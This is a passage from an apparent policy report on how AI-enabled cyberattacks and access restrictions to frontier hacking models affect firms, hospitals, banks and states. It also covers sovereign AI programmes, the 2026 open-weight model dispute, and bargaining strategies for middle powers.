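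| Volunteer maintainers of open-source software | High: millions of systems contain their code | Fair: free scans and open-weight models | Poor: too little time | Murphy and Stone, Anthropic |
| Small firms | Rising: cheaper attacks make them worth the effort | Good: few need the best model | Poor, unless a cloud company does it for them | Murphy and Stone, Woodward and Rogoyski |
| Banks | High: attackers want money, and losses can spread | Good: they can pay for two suppliers | Good: large security teams | Woodward and Rogoyski |
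| Large software makers and security firms | High: one break-in can reach millions of users | Good for the largest, worse for firms tied to one model | Good: they can fix their own code | Murphy and Stone |
| States with little AI capability | High: ransomware led Costa Rica to declare an emergency in 2022 | Poor: little hardware to run an open-weight model | Poor: few specialists | Woodward and Rogoyski |
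| Middle powers such as the EU, UK, Japan and India | Medium: capable agencies, but many old systems | Fair: open-weight models and some chips | Fair: better in government than in small organisations | Woodward and Rogoyski, CNAS |
| Producer states | Medium: capable agencies, but many trailing-edge companies | Good: their own models | Uneven: fast at leading firms, slow elsewhere | Murphy and Stone, CNAS |

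Most of the organisations that attacks would hurt worst could not be pressured by denying them access to hacking models. A rural clinic that has never used one would lose a lot in an attack, but it loses nothing directly when a developer cuts off its country. A bank that scans its code with a hacking model every night would notice the same day. Among states, middle powers have the most to lose from a refusal, because they have the staff to use the best models but cannot make them.

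### Why small targets lose their protection

Organisations with outdated security have escaped most attacks so far because skilled attackers are scarce. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 British government survey in which 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor login, and 19 percent had trained any staff in security during the past year. Many firms without these protections were in effect relying on criminals with limited time to choose richer targets.

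AI makes small organisations, such as dental practices, more likely targets. An attacker who weighs costs goes after a target only if the chance of success multiplied by the takings exceeds the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attempt costs $5,000 in skilled work and succeeds one time in twenty. Only targets that would yield more than $100,000 are then worth attacking. If an AI agent cuts the cost to $50, the threshold falls to $1,000, and nearly every dental practice becomes a possible target even though its defences haven't changed. Beginners can also use a model to guide them through an attack, so more people can try.

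The 2017 break-in at the American credit agency Equifax shows why a better scanner may not protect such an organisation. That March, the government warned the company about a critical flaw in web software it used. Staff began patching at once but missed an old application. In May, Chinese state hackers got in through it and copied the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the break-in. An AI system that lists every machine and program might have found the forgotten application. But an audit years earlier had recommended such a list and automatic patching, and Equifax had not followed the advice.

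The company later paid at least $380 million in compensation, about $2.60 for each person whose records the hackers took. When most of the harm falls on customers, managers have less reason to pay for prevention. Those who wait until after an attack to act may also find nobody to hire, because security specialists are already scarce and a wave of attacks across many industries would mean many companies needed them at once.

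Murphy and Stone's August 2025 forecast of a surge in attacks rests on economic reasoning and past cases, not on a count of AI-run attacks. A year later, Woodward and Rogoyski still described the known cases as instances, not an established trend, but like Murphy and Stone, they expect small and medium-sized businesses to be hit hardest.

The smallest firms may fare better than medium-sized ones. A shop that keeps its email and accounts with a large cloud company gets security fixes automatically, while a medium-sized manufacturer with its own servers and custom-built programs does not. The worst-off organisations may therefore be those big enough to run old systems but too small to employ a security team.

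### Hospitals, utilities and volunteers

Hospitals and utilities often cannot repair their equipment even when they know what is wrong with it. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 in OpenSSL, a program that protects internet connections, had a simple fix. But makers of industrial control systems and other devices had built OpenSSL into their products, so customers had to wait for them to rebuild and test the software. This took weeks, and it never happened if the maker had gone out of business.

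The WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England in 2017, two months after Microsoft issued a patch. It hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). Murphy and Stone put the losses above $4 billion, some 16,000 times the roughly $250,000 that victims paid in ransom.

A state could do great harm to hospitals with few resources, but it would have trouble using that harm to win concessions. Chatham House describes the worm's spread as accidental, and an attacker that cannot control where a worm spreads cannot promise to spare those who give in. The pressure would also fall on the government responsible for the hospitals, because the hospitals have nothing to concede. Denying hospitals access to an AI model would achieve even less, since few would run it themselves. They depend more on whether the makers of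 their equipment have access to the model and use it.

When volunteer software maintainers fall behind on fixing flaws, other people bear most of the damage. Murphy and Stone note that very small groups maintain projects that millions of systems use. An attacker with a large budget can use models to examine the code in more detail than the maintainers have time for. The attacker can also use them to look for several similar flaws, so that one patch does not end the attack. In mid-2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar flaw that Microsoft had not patched. A volunteer with a day job could take much longer than Microsoft to respond.

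Anthropic's free scans have given maintainers of important projects access to its strongest models, but someone still has to sort the reports and write the patches. Paying people to do this work would probably help these projects more than a stronger model would.

### Who may end up safer

Large software makers and banks have the staff to act on what a model finds. IBM's 2024 study of data breaches, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security saved more than $2 million per breach on average. Such organisations probably also have newer systems and better staff, so AI may explain only part of the savings. In a clearer case, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the database program SQLite in July 2025 that only attackers knew about, in time for a patch to come out before they used it.

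Murphy and Stone expect defenders' gains to grow. Defenders control their own networks, so with enough investment they can watch everything on them, and AI review should leave fewer flaws per line of new code. But most code in use today is old, and AI systems are worse at reworking old programs than at writing new ones. Companies that write a lot of new software and can replace the old will therefore benefit first.

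Individual banks are well placed to defend themselves, but they depend on one another. In 2024 the International Monetary Fund found that the largest losses from cyber incidents had grown fourfold since 2017, and it feared that attacks on banks and similar firms could unsettle the whole financial system. In mid-May 2026 Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system internationally. Canada's finance minister, quoted by RUSI, compared the uncertainty about Anthropic with the crisis over the Strait of Hormuz. These reactions are evidence that officials are worried, but not that losses have risen since Mythos Preview appeared. If the largest banks do become harder to rob, criminals may turn to the banks' smaller suppliers and customers.

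### What states can build for themselves

Governments have responded to their dependence on foreign AI with "sovereign AI", publicly funded projects to build up computing power, models or data at home. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that all but a handful of states can do this only in part. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual unit of frontier computing in 2026, costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of development costs, and money alone does not buy the leading companies' experience.

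The cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls quickly. Better training methods alone halve the compute needed about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost a few million in 2026. A determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's, but its attackers may have a more capable one.

The next table lists five programmes, and most of the details come from Woodward and Rogoyski. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the Indian supercomputer, which the United Arab Emirates agreed in February 2026 to fund, with the American company Cerebras as a partner.

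| Country or bloc | What it is building | What it still needs from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Its own Falcon models and a five-gigawatt campus, with about $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | American chips, on American conditions |
| European Union | Four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each, within a €200 billion investment target | Chips |
| United Kingdom | Twenty times more public compute by 2030, and a national open-weight model due in late 2026 | Frontier models |
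| India | Models for Indian languages and a supercomputer | Money and chips |
| Japan | Selected models and compute as a fallback | Parts from global supply chains |

xAI's Colossus 2, a single American site, has about 550,000 chips. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of British plans, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

CNAS now tracks 184 projects. Ten countries account for roughly 90 percent of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan for nearly two-thirds, though these totals include both announced plans and money already spent. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects name a foreign partner, and about half involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31 to 37 percent since April. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure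 projects.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that sovereign AI projects span 67 countries, but 40 percent of those countries have only one. More governments are training models from scratch because they fear losing foreign suppliers. All of these models lag far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model, Apertus, and found that it translated confidential documents better than one of Meta's models, but translation is much easier than finding flaws in an operating system.

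Building its own data centres protects a country from American leverage more than CNAS implies. CNAS concludes that this only moves the country's dependence from American cloud companies to American chips, but chips already in a government's building keep running under an export ban, which gives it time to negotiate or look for other suppliers. Washington can end access to a closed model within days.

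Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper package for states that start with little. Domestic computers that can run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and a team to test models and train people to use them costs tens of millions a year.

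In a related proposal published by RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan suggests a British-controlled security platform that could use several models. It would send ordinary work to the best foreign model and keep sensitive code on models running in Britain. Operators could switch suppliers without rebuilding everything, and they could compare the models' results to see which kinds of flaw the domestic ones miss.

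### Open-weight models and the July dispute

All these plans rely on a good model that a government can run itself, which for most countries means one whose weights someone else has published. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the blogger foxphilip wrote in *5 Takes on Mythos* that open-weight models might need one to two years to catch up. Less than six months later, Anthropic said that comparable open-weight models had arrived.

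Downloading a model's weights is easier than running the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, nearly twice the 35 needed just to hold it in memory. At the rental price used earlier of $5.60 per chip per hour, 64 chips would cost about $3.1 million a year. A ministry or a large bank could pay that, but a small hospital could not. Small users will normally use such a model through a cloud company, which a government can order to stop offering it.

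This became a practical worry in July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the commerce secretary and the White House's science adviser to base any safeguards on what a model can do, who uses it and how, instead of restricting publication. Two days later a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mozilla argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect.

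OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign the second statement as first published, and Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Axios report that both companies were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Each camp's position closely matches its commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers when a free model is good enough.

A ban on hosting Chinese models in the United States would bind law-abiding defenders, but it would not stop a foreign spy agency or a criminal group with its own computers. The main argument for restrictions is that anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model. A ban might hinder unskilled attackers, who tend to rent models from cloud companies. The Little Tech letter concedes that these companies can verify users, keep logs and limit the rate of use.

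The letter also distinguishes between a service run by a company in a rival state and published weights that run on domestic machines. The foreign company keeps control only over the service, so the letter accepts stricter rules for using such services in government and critical infrastructure. If Washington adopted this distinction, dependent states could keep open models as a fallback. If it did not, and pressed allies to follow its restrictions, American decisions could limit their access to both closed and open models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store lawful copies of the weights, with enough chips to run them, and to practise switching over. The European Commission has signed contracts with four European cloud providers, and an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine similarly argues that untested alternatives for cloud services offer little protection in a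 crisis.

American models are more common than Chinese ones in national projects. Three-fifths of the foreign models that governments have adapted are American, and Meta's Llama is the most popular. CNAS found Chinese models in only six countries. These counts mostly cover projects for language and public services, but the best open-weight models for hacking have been Chinese.

### The case for European frontier models

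Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of the French AI company Mistral, thinks Europe should not settle for models that others publish. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* summarises a column he wrote in Le Monde. He disagrees with those who want Europe to let the United States and China pay for frontier models and to build applications on top, as it did with the internet. He argues that nobody owned the internet's open protocols, whereas the owner of a closed model can decide what the applications can do, raise prices, retire a version or cut access without notice. He predicts that Europe would pay trillions of euros in licences for second-tier export versions.

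Events since June partly support Mensch, because approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back before European ones did. But he gives no basis in the article for the figure of trillions, and his company would receive some of the investment he wants.

The main objection is cost. Research for CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American companies, estimated that sovereign AI would cost Europe €115 billion over ten years, compared with the EU's own upper estimate of €18 billion. CCIA's members have a reason to prefer a high number, but Woodward and Rogoyski's figures are also discouraging. They expect a single training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If a run costs $1 billion in 2027 and the cost grows 2.4 times a year, the average since 2016, a run would cost about $14 billion in 2030, which is more than the average yearly spending in CCIA's estimate.

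Mensch's argument is about the whole economy and is weaker for security alone. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need the best model. A European model six months behind the leaders would also compete with free Chinese ones of similar quality. Its advantage would be that neither Washington nor Beijing could withhold the next version, although Europe would still need imported chips to train it.

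### Bargaining alone or together

Most countries will therefore have to bargain for the strongest models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), most of the world had no participating organisation even after Anthropic widened access to Mythos in June. In February, Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommended national strategies for developing and using AI. Chatham House's June commentary on Mythos describes two ways for a middle power to deal with the gap in security. It can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access, or it can coordinate with other middle powers.

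Aligning with the United States is quicker, and the Emirates have benefited from it, but it does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. Chatham House's commentary appeared on 3 June, nine days before the United States cut off its closest allies along with everyone else. It suggests that countries coordinate through the existing network of public bodies that study AI risks, which includes the EU, Britain, Japan and Kenya. These countries could share warnings, send response teams across borders and negotiate as a bloc. AI developers want these countries' trust as customers and want to avoid a disruption that spreads through every system at once.

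A bloc might deter a threat that a single country could not. Suppose a producer state wants a concession worth $30 million from a small country, and cutting that country off would cost $5 million in lost sales. If the producer state always carries out its threats and thinks the country has a 50 percent chance of yielding, it can expect to gain $12.5 million by making the threat. Now suppose eight such countries promise to change suppliers together if any one of them loses access. A cutoff would then cost $40 million, and the producer state would lose $5 million on average by making the same threat.

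The promise must also be believable, and coordination is likely to fail here because seven countries would have to give up the better model for the sake of the eighth, while the producer state could offer any of them a separate deal. Access has so far spread through separate arrangements. Britain's AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview in April, the EU held its own talks, and the Emirates signed their own agreement. The EU's plan for AI and cybersecurity, published in July, consists mostly of recommendations and relies on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

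Middle powers control some goods the producer states need, notably Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to use this leverage to obtain published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Threatening to withhold these goods would be expensive for the countries that make them, so the leverage is more useful for negotiating a long-term agreement than for ending a sudden cutoff.

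States with little capability have nothing comparable to offer. Woodward and Rogoyski think a pound spent on basic security almost certainly protects them more today than a pound spent on training models, because the AI-run attacks known so far have exploited old passwords and missing updates. Fixing these would also protect clinics and ministries from ordinary criminals, and no foreign government could later take that protection away.
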